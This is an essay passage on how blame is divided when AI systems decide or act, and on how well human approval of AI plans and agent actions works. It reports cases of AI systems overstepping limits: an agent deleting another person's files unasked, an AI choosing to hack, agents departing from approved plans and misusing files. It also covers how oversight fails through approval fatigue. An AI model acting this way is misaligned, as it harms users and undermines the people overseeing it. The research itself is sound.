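Ordinary people tend to put more blame on the party with more of a duty and ability to prevent the harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in imagined lawsuits over accidents involving an AI system. Using a model of blame by Malle and two colleagues, they asked whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. The jurors then divided the fault. When two parties had both caused the harm by accident, the one with more of the duty and ability to prevent it got at least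 as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the jurors' shares were shuffled at random. Parties with the same duty and ability often got quite different shares, so these factors predict who gets more blame better than they predict how much.

### The delegator's defence

If the manager lets her deputy choose instead, she can defend herself with a short argument:

1. I am to blame only for what I decide.
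2. I did not decide to close the north clinic.
3. So I am not to blame for closing it.

The argument is valid, but it relies on the false premise that people are to blame only for what they decide. Nguyen and colleagues trained their jurors with the example of a surgeon whose patient dies of an infection because he didn't wash his hands. He didn't decide that the patient should die, and perhaps didn't even decide to skip washing, but he is at fault because he could have foreseen and prevented the infection. The manager therefore has to defend a weaker claim, that she is to blame only for what she decides or could have foreseen and prevented, and under that claim it no longer helps her much to say that the deputy decided.

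The deputy decided to close the north clinic, but she chose him to make that decision. She knew that he cared mostly about patient numbers, and she could have made the decision herself. She has three replies.

She can say that the deputy is an adult who chose freely, so the closure is his doing. People do tend to think this way. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who noticed that people looking for the cause of a harm tend to choose a free and deliberate human act over a natural event. But the deputy's free choice shows only that he is to blame, and two people can be to blame for the same thing. If one person plans a robbery and another carries it out, both are guilty. The receivers in Zurich punished a delegating dictator less and his delegate more, as if there were a fixed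 amount of blame to divide, but nothing in ethics requires blame to work that way.

She can also say that she couldn't have foreseen his choice. This is a good reply if she picked a competent deputy and had no idea which clinic he would close. It fails if she picked him because she knew he would close the north clinic, since she then effectively made the decision herself. The Zurich dictators were between these cases, because 40% of their delegates chose the unfair split.

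Her best reply is that the objection about keeping the choice would blame too many people. A hospital director could have kept every choice in the building, but it would be absurd to blame her for everything the staff decide. Someone who delegates because the delegate knows more or has more time does nothing wrong. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who had no good reason to delegate, and especially to those who did it to avoid blame, which was the only obvious reason the Zurich dictators had.

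So the defence works for a manager who delegates for a good reason and chooses her delegate with care. It doesn't work for the dictators, although the receivers mostly let them off. Managers are most tempted to use it in painful tradeoffs, where they need it least. Someone loses whichever option the manager picks, so she wouldn't deserve much blame for making a reasonable choice herself.

### When no person made the choice

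If the delegate is an algorithm, the manager can't say that a free adult made the choice. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) take from the philosopher Peter Strawson the view that blaming someone makes sense only if they can understand what their actions do to other people. They argue that companies make a mistake when they extend this kind of accountability from employees to AI agents. If they are right, blame for the algorithm's choice has to fall on a person or on nobody.

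Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the blame for what a machine does sometimes falls on nobody, and called this a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. He argued that people aren't responsible for what they could neither predict nor control, and that the machine can't be responsible for anything.

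The weak point is the claim about prediction. The hospital may be unable to predict which plan will be bad, but if it knows that 50 in every 1,000 are, it can predict that some patients will be hurt. Someone who knowingly takes a risk can be at fault even without knowing who will suffer. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that industrial disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger look like freak accidents, but that people usually knew about the hazards and didn't act on them because of money, politics or the way their organisations worked. Before the Challenger launch, for example, some people working on the shuttle knew that its seals could fail.

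There may also be too many responsible people rather than too few. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, contrast the gap with what the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls "responsibility abundance", in which several people could be responsible and it is unclear how to divide responsibility among them. The clinic plan involves the programmers, the company that sold the software, the board that bought it and the manager who signed. Each could have acted differently, and each can blame the others.

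The law can also make somebody pay without settling who deserves blame. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on his employer. The court combined the two shares, and because the total of 64% was above the state's 60% threshold, the victim could collect the full compensation from the employer alone. Treating an AI system like an employee would make the company that runs it liable for the system's share of the fault, and treating it like a faulty product would often do the same.

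The responsibility gap remains only where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something nobody could have expected. This also happens with bridges and medicines, and people then call it an accident. In practice, there may be more danger that people will blame whoever was closest.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can do the same for automated systems. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having little control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

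Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed. A valve opened to release pressure but jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

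The operators turned a minor accident into a major one, and newspapers and official reports said so. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the part of the plant that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. The managers had also known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves.

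The headline is wrong because the operators did not meet both conditions for deserved blame. They had control in the sense that their hands were on the switches, but through no fault of their own they lacked the knowledge they needed. The people who designed the control room and ran the plant had more influence over what the operators could know, but they received much less of the public blame.

Elish makes a similar case about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. An Airbus pilot gives instructions to a computer, which moves the plane's control surfaces. A pilot who relies on a computer for nearly the whole flight may have to take over suddenly when something has already gone wrong, and people will then judge him as if he had been in control all along.

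These cases show how a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often it does, because Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea. Kroll and colleagues mention a similar case, the Boeing 737 MAX, whose new automated subsystem worked differently from an earlier military version. Boeing did not tell the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues also think that much current work on AI safety passes responsibility down to junior developers or to the people who use the products.

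### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote about the crash, the driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

In 2019, a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

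She is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, concluded that she had been looking at her phone and that the crash probably happened because she wasn't watching the road. She could have braked, and watching the road was her job, so she deserved some of the blame.

But the board also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and for doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The car's sensors had picked up the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The company had more control over the outcome than the driver did, but the driver was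 the only one who faced criminal charges. An operator who is partly at fault can therefore still be a crumple zone, if she takes more of the blame than her control would justify.

### An AI as a teammate

Accidents can't show whether people would have blamed the operator less if she had worked with another person instead of a machine. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing in the story indicated which teammate had made it. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

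Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two teammates. The table shows the average share, out of 100, that they gave to the human employee.

| The team's mistake | The employee was | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | The participant | 40.81 | 47.81 | 7.00 |
| Falsified financial information | Somebody else | 51.42 | 64.59 | 13.17 |
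| Wrong file numbers | Somebody else | 53.83 | 64.96 | 11.13 |
| Loans that customers couldn't repay | The participant | 48.49 | 58.85 | 10.36 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | Somebody else | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | The participant | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 |

(For falsified information, Nyilasy and colleagues' summary table puts the difference at 14.17, but the averages in their text give 13.17.)

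The human employee got a larger share in every comparison when the teammate was an AI, even when participants were judging themselves. Participants gave themselves about 8 to 10 points less than they gave somebody else in the same position, but this did not cancel the effect of the AI.

Each point of responsibility the employee gained on the slider was a point the teammate lost, so the experiments can't show whether people judge the employee more harshly or hold an AI less responsible than they would a colleague. The AI still got between a third and a little over half of the responsibility. In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with it gave it more than they gave themselves.

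People also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When both teammates were human, most people put the slider near the middle, which makes sense because nothing distinguished the two. When one was an AI, the answers in the experiment on falsified information were about twice as spread out. A manager who signs an AI's plan can't be sure how much of the blame people will assign her, even if she knows the average.

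Nyilasy and colleagues think people assign the human more of the responsibility because they see her as freer to choose. In the experiment on falsified information and file numbers, participants rated the employee as having more autonomy than her AI teammate, and this accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility. Participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Two other explanations failed, since people did not feel that the AI threatened their worth as employees, and the extra responsibility did not depend on how much of a mind they thought the AI had.

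Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split of the blame as the correct answer, since the stories gave no reason to blame either teammate. But the stories didn't specify who had the final say, and participants may have assumed that the employee could overrule the AI but not the reverse, as would be true in many banks. If so, giving her more than half the blame was reasonable. The experiments therefore don't show that people blame humans unfairly.

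### Where an AI's share of the fault goes

Participants in an experiment can assign part of the blame to an AI, but a court can find only people and organisations at fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested what jurors would do with the fault they wanted to assign to the AI. In one of their cases, a restaurant owner shares a website server with a neighbour who runs an electronics shop. The owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds that the server is full and deletes old files without asking him. Most of the files belong to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

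Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that made and ran the AI, and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI can't be legally at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. One juror blamed the AI for 65% of the lost data and gave the company no separate blame, because the company had not been directly involved in the deletion.

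Jurors differed a great deal in how they divided the fault without the AI. For example, three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript all began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows how each of them divided it once the AI was left out.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
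| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Gave it to the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That count includes every judgment in which the company did not take the AI's whole share, even if the juror simply removed the AI and kept the other shares in proportion, as many did. The victim or the user got more than a proportional share in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

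The lower figure better measures whether people shift an AI's blame onto others, because it doesn't depend on the assumption that the company should take all of it. Some people do make that assumption, including one juror who wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The view is reasonable because the company chose how the AI would behave and can insure itself against mistakes.

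Under most states' rules, a victim receives less compensation when jurors shift fault to her, and she may be unable to collect the share they shift to a user with no money. The jurors decided without deliberating together, and all had college degrees, so real juries may divide fault differently.

### When people blame the AI less than the human

Carro and Lagnado varied who gave the orders and who carried them out. In each story, somebody hacks bank accounts. Participants in Britain and America rated how much blame the human and the AI each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't force them to blame the other less.

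| What happened | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

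People blamed the AI less than the human when the human had specified the crime or carried it out. They blamed the AI more only when it had chosen the crime itself. A human who hacked on instructions got a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did the same. Participants seem to have thought that the human could have refused but the AI had little choice, which fits the result on autonomy in the bank experiments.

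These stories are closer to delegation than the ones about the bank. A human who asked only for money got 37 points less blame than one who asked for hacking, so leaving the method to the machine protected her. But she still got 50 out of 100 for an innocent request. Even when the AI chose the goal too, the human got 49, perhaps because she had been using it.

People also blame the human user less when the story mentions someone else. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a failed safety test or never run one, participants rated the developer highly responsible and the user less responsible than before, especially when the AI had chosen to hack. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the idea that people stop holding humans responsible when a machine acts by itself.

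### Why delegators escape and signers don't

The dictators in Zurich avoided most of the blame by letting someone else decide, while Uber's safety driver faced criminal charges for what a machine did. These results are compatible because a manager who must sign an algorithm's plan still has a choice to make, so she isn't the one delegating. The hospital's board delegated the choice when it bought the algorithm and gave her the job of approving its plans.

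On this reading, the organisation is the delegator and the signer is the last human with the right to decide, so the board corresponds to the dictator in the Zurich experiment and the manager to the delegate. Receivers took three times as much from a delegate who chose the unfair split as from the dictator who had let him choose. If patients think the same way, they will be angrier with the manager than with the board, although the board had more control over the plan's quality and how long she had to check it.

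This reading also explains why a die protected the dictators less than a delegate did. A dictator who rolls a die is still the last human to make a decision. It also explains why people who followed selfish advice from an AI still got about four-fifths of the usual punishment. The radiologists whom jurors blamed for missing what the software had found are a similar case, because they had the final say.

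The bank experiments support only the part of this reading about the signer. The human got a larger share of the responsibility when nobody else on the team seemed free to choose. But the slider did not include the bank, so the experiments can't show whether the bank escaped blame.

The mock-juror experiment did include a company, but it only weakly supports the idea that people concentrate blame on the last human. If they did, most of the AI's share should have gone to the user. More jurors divided it in proportion, and some gave extra to the victims, who had no say over what the AI did. The company in those cases had sold the AI and didn't employ the user, so it was not quite in the board's position. The user had not approved the harmful step either. The restaurant owner, for example, learned about the deleted files only afterwards.

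The hacking stories contradict the simplest form of the reading, in which blame falls on the last human in the chain. That human was the woman who asked for money, but people blamed the AI more than her because it had chosen the method. Blame also depends on who chose the harmful method, and people will blame a machine for that choice if no person made it.

Signing off on an algorithm's plan may increase a manager's blame even if she had no real chance to spot the mistake. A manager who tells the algorithm to save money and lets it act is like the user who asked for money and got a blame score of 50. If the algorithm first shows her a plan to close the north clinic and she signs it, she is more like the user who asked for hacking and got 87, because she has approved the method as well as the goal. Nobody has tested this. An experiment would need to use the same harmful plan throughout, vary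 only whether a person had to approve it, and measure blame for the organisation as well as the manager.

The puzzle experiment also provides some evidence against this reading. The delegator was the last human involved, so she should have had no protection, yet strangers were more lenient after an algorithm failed than after the participant did. That result is weak evidence, though. The spokespersons who lost money for announcing somebody else's unfair split are a bigger problem for the reading. They had no right to decide anything, so people sometimes punish whoever is in front of them.

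Blame doesn't always stop at the last person involved. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that people held Volkswagen's executives more accountable for the emissions scandal than its mechanics, because the mechanics had acted under pressure from above. Who gets blamed may depend on what people know. In the hacking stories, blame shifted from the user to the developer because participants read about the safety test, whereas early newspaper reports on Three Mile Island included little about the control room's design. A signer is probably least likely to be blamed when the pressure on her is public, as it became for the case managers who reportedly had to stay within 1% of an algorithm's prediction.

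### The signer's own defence

The manager who signed did decide, so she can't use the delegator's defence. She has to argue that she lacked the control or knowledge that would make her blameworthy. She could show that she would have lost her job for refusing, that she had no other plan to sign, or that she couldn't have seen the mistake in the algorithm's output. People who oversaw a drone with only one available action reasonably felt less responsible for the crash.

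This is a better argument than most delegators have, but it is harder to make to other people, because the signer has to explain away her own signature instead of pointing to somebody else who chose. She usually needs evidence that the organisation holds, such as how many plans she had to approve that day and whether anyone had warned the board about the software. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that companies record who could override a recommendation and how the decision was reached, so that blame matches control. Those records could help the manager defend herself, so a board that hopes to leave the blame with her has a reason not to keep them.

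## Human approval of plans written by AI systems

So far, the hospital manager could only sign or refuse one plan from one algorithm. The hospital could instead have several AI systems draft competing plans and others criticise them, then let a person choose before anyone acts. Eric Drexler proposed a version of this in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) as an alternative to a common picture in AI safety research, in which one powerful system pursues its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out.

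### What the open agency model leaves to people

In Drexler's open agency model, people give several AI models a goal and limits such as a budget and a schedule, and the models write a variety of plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help select one. More systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while independent monitors look for reasons to revise it. Drexler thinks this suits long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he sees little wrong with letting a single system drive a car or play a board game.

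People still set goals, steer the selection and oversee the work. Drexler doesn't specify how much of the selecting people should do themselves, but he hopes they can follow the plans. A plan has to be clear enough for other systems to act on, so a person may be able to read it too, and he suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. That rule favours well-explained plans, which aren't always good.

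A commenter on the post objected that choosing among plans conveys very little of what people want. A plan for a serious project contains thousands of bytes of information, and a byte is about one letter of text. Picking one plan out of four billion would convey only four bytes, and the hospital manager who picks one of three conveys about a fifth of a byte. The commenter would rather have people compare two drafts at a time and use each answer to shape the next drafts.

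The manager's choice still matters, because a single yes or no can keep a clinic open. But the commenter is right that almost everything else in the plan comes from the goal she set and the models' guesses about what she meant.

### Three plans for two clinics

Suppose the manager receives three plans of about 40 pages each. Plan A closes the north clinic, and Plan B closes the south clinic. Plan C also closes the north clinic, but cuts the south clinic's hours to pay for a nurse who visits the north once a week. The planning system has marked Plan A as recommended.

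If a consultant had told her to close the north clinic, she would have one decision to weigh. Plan A contains dozens, about staff, buses, medical records and the lease. If it has 40 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is about a one in three chance that the plan contains a mistake, usually in only one step. If she can only sign or refuse, she has to reject the other 39 steps to stop that one.

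Plans also contain value choices that are easy to miss. To rank the plans, the system has to weigh one patient's loss against another's. Suppose, leaving Plan C aside, that the north clinic has 1,000 patients and the south clinic has 3,000. If the south clinic closes, its patients will wait months for an appointment, which the system counts as one unit of harm each. If the north clinic closes, its patients will lose the only doctor nearby, which the system counts as *w* units each. Closing the north clinic then does 1,000*w* units of harm and closing the south clinic does 3,000, so the system will recommend closing the north clinic if *w* is below 3 and the south clinic if *w* is above 3.

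Data about clinics can't determine what *w* should be, because it expresses how much one person's loss matters compared with another's. If the manager signs Plan A, she approves the plan's value of *w* even if she never notices it. It might appear on page 31 as "access penalty: 2.0", which looks like a technical setting, or the model might never have stated it.

She can't easily check the evaluations either. If a critic model predicts that closing the north clinic will cause one extra death every two years, she would need the patient records and another model to test the prediction. Three critics who agree would be reassuring if they were independent, as Drexler wants. But he also points out that his model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so a copy of the AI model that wrote the plan could also criticise it, and would probably miss the same things.

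Finally, the system might not do what the approved plan says. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines a common design in which one component writes a plan and passes it to another that isn't forced to follow it. The paper calls any mismatch between the plan and what the system does the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". The manager might sign Plan A because it includes a bus for the north clinic's patients, and the system might drop the bus when the quotes come in too high. Her approval is only useful if a person or another program checks that the work still matches the plan.

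### What people do when agents ask permission

People already approve the work of AI systems many times a day. Software agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using other services. Many of them ask the user for permission before a risky step. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve actions as they come up. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by another model, which gave them little insight or control.

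To find out how users respond to permission requests from AI agents, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

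These are self-reports, so they don't establish how often people approve requests or what share of bad requests they reject. Respondents who say they read carefully may be right, but they can't know about the mistakes they missed.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Salerno and colleagues quote an older figure of 93%, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes "approval fatigue" as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. As with the two managers who had the same approval rate, a high rate alone can't confirm that users have stopped paying close attention, because most requests are probably harmless.

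Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. They therefore seem to read plans more closely, perhaps because a plan is in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done any work. But this figure doesn't measure the share of bad plans that users catch either. Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans users approved.

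### Measuring what people catch

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a single dangerous command. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The benefits caseworkers had shown no such decline. The testers' results are better evidence that attention fades, although some of those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

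The rubber-stamp test also requires knowing how many safe commands the same testers refused, which Anthropic did not report. If they refused about 3%, as ordinary users do, they were only 11 percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing permission requests with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. By subtraction, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the tester and the reviewer.

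People did far better in an experiment about everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

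Participants supervised in one of three ways. The first group had to approve or reject each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data), then decided only the cases that fell under "ask".

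| How people supervised | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| AI model filtered the actions | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| Set their own rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The first group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excess ones, so they were not approving everything automatically. The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, yet felt as much in control as the others. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later, and then said yes two-thirds of the time. Yan can't explain why they approved more. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that the rules have already filtered out anything serious.

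Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excess if nobody had asked for it, which could include helpful steps as well as dangerous commands. Of those who approved every action, 88% were happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap between the 60% and 14% catch rates. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what would happen and to whom, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the request. Anthropic's testers saw commands, and only one was bad. The hospital manager's 40-page plan falls somewhere between, since it is in ordinary language but its mistakes are rare and buried.

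In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the result. The researchers think that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

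Participation also demanded a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and made the plan worse in some tasks. He and colleagues measured trust and how well the tasks turned out, so their main results don't show how often people caught bad plans. The results do suggest that a manager's edits could damage a good plan as well as repair a bad one.

### Judging before the recommendation appears

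A manager who forms her own view before she sees the recommendation can compare the two. The dermatology doctors, who answered each question before they saw the AI's answer, resisted its mistakes better than the benefits caseworkers, who saw the chatbot's suggestions from the start. But neither experiment varied whether people judged first, and the doctors knew their subject better, so the order may explain little of the difference.

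The manager could decide *w* before opening the plans, though she can't write her own 40-page plan first without making the planners unnecessary. To decide *w*, she could ask herself how many patients' long waits she would accept to spare one patient the loss of the only doctor nearby. If her answer is four and Plan A assumed two, she has found the most important disagreement without reading the rest of the plan.

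People sometimes approve actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle various actions. Among the people who wrote rules, 56 of the approval requests they received were for excess actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the manager's number would protect patients better if the hospital automatically sent back any plan that contradicted it. Fixed rules can also block necessary actions, however. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules blocked 31 excess actions and 11 necessary ones.

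### Removing the ranking

The planning system could show the manager all three plans without marking one as recommended. She would then probably look harder at Plans B and C, since people tend to follow recommendations.

She might not choose better, though. If the ranking is good, hiding it deprives her of useful information. The caseworkers did better with the chatbot's suggestions than without them, and the people overseeing the drone were most accurate when the AI left them only one action.

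Removing the recommendation also has a social drawback, because people facing hard choices rate advisers lower for leaving the decision to them. People also delegate more when a choice is hard, so a manager with three unranked plans might ask a general-purpose chatbot which one is best and sign that plan. The hospital would then have a recommendation again, but from a system that nobody had checked.

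McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to withhold recommendations in borderline cases suggests a compromise. The system could recommend a plan outright only if it came first for every reasonable value of *w*. Otherwise, it could tell the manager that Plan A is better if *w* is below 3 and Plan B if it is above 3. She would still have the system's help with the facts, but she would make the value choice herself. This would be harder for a plan with a dozen such weights, and it would still need testing with real approvers.

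### Written reasons

The hospital could also require the manager to write down why she signed or refused, but a short reason may accomplish little. Kentucky's bail law required judges to give a reason for overriding a recommendation of lenient bail, and they still overrode most of them. Writing a phrase such as "flight risk" doesn't deter a judge who disagrees or show whether he thought about the defendant.

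An organisation that requires reasons only for refusing a plan makes signing it easier. A better rule would require reasons for both decisions, or ask more of the person who signs, for example by having her name the plan's weakest step. However, she could have a language model write that for her.

Reasons supplied by the AI, however, can persuade people to accept a mistake, as the AI's sources did with some of the dermatology doctors. He and colleagues' finding about plausible plans supports this. Good writing in Plan A is therefore poor evidence that the plan is good, especially if the system has already discarded badly explained plans.

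### Approving effects instead of steps

A clear description of a step may still omit its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not reveal the effects (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a routine build command can look harmless even if a program it launches copies the user's passwords. The reports include only failures and weaknesses, so they can't show how often review works.

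Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user has seen and accepted them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. That is promising, but the user would still have to notice the problem. Salerno and colleagues also mention an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps rather than only at the end. That preference doesn't show whether people would catch the agent's mistakes.

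The manager could apply the same idea by suspending the north clinic for a month while keeping its lease and staff. She would then see how many patients missed appointments before she made the closure final. The hospital would have to pay for both clinics in the meantime, and reopening the north clinic couldn't undo some harms, such as the death of a patient with chest pains during the trial month.

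### Planting bad plans

Anthropic's study shows that an organisation can plant bad proposals safely, because it changed only the text on the screen. It doesn't show that planting them makes people more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, and none knew which behaviour the study was measuring.

Big plans are also rare, so a manager may never see the 20 planted recommendations needed to measure her catch rate well. Four a year would still be enough to identify someone who signs nearly everything, though not to tell a good approver from an average one. A manager who catches 60% of bad plans would approve all four less than 3% of the time, while one who refuses 3% of plans at random would approve all four about 89% of the time.

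Writing a realistic bad plan to test the manager takes work, and reading it takes a day of her time. She might also dismiss an oddity in a real plan as another test, or refuse good plans to be safe. The hospital should therefore count the good plans she refuses as well as the bad ones she signs.

An automatic reviewer would avoid some of these problems, and Anthropic's reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. An automatic reviewer can check Plan A for arithmetic errors or a missing bus contract, but it can't settle the value of *w* without making the choice that the manager was supposed to make.

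### Judging how she decided

An organisation can hold people accountable for their results or for how they made their decisions. The second is called process accountability. Under process accountability, the hospital would ask whether the manager read the plan, tested its main assumptions and consulted the people it affected. It would not penalise her for a bad result if she had done all that.

The main argument for protecting careful decisions from blame is that the blame threshold can lead an approver to sign plans she thinks are probably mistaken. If she faces no penalty for a wrong signature or a wrong refusal after deciding carefully, she can choose what is best for the patients. She would also have reason to order the independent review she skipped, because it might change her decision and is part of deciding carefully.

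Observers give some credit for a careful process, as mock jurors did to the radiologist who read a scan twice, but about half the jurors still faulted him. The hospital can promise not to punish a careful manager, but it can't promise that the newspapers or the patient's family won't blame the manager.

It is less clear whether process accountability improves the decisions themselves. Nothing real depended on what Yan's participants approved, so that experiment can't show whether having to explain themselves would have made them stricter. Process accountability can also turn into paperwork, because a manager who is judged on whether she reviewed the plan can tick a box saying she did. Planted bad plans would help detect this, because if a manager follows every step and still signs them, the process doesn't work.

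Some employers do roughly the opposite. If the reporting on NaviHealth is right, it held its case managers accountable for agreeing with the algorithm, not for results or for care.

### Naming who chose the values

The hospital could also record who chose each value in the plan. The board might set *w* and sign for it, while the manager answers for checking the facts. That would match responsibility to control better than a single signature at the end. Participants in the hotel experiments delegated less when they would remain officially responsible, so the board might also be less willing to pass the hard choice down.

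Yan's results suggest that people will resist committing to a rule in advance. Every private-data request in that experiment was excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all with no downside, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Their choice was reasonable, since they didn't know what requests were coming. A board might likewise prefer to decide *w* case by case, and the manager would then face the first case with a deadline and no value for *w*.

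Naming owners can also make things worse. If the form lists the manager as the owner of a weight that the software company chose and nobody showed her, the hospital has formally made her a moral crumple zone. To avoid this, the record would have to state who signed, who could have changed *w*, and when they learned of it.
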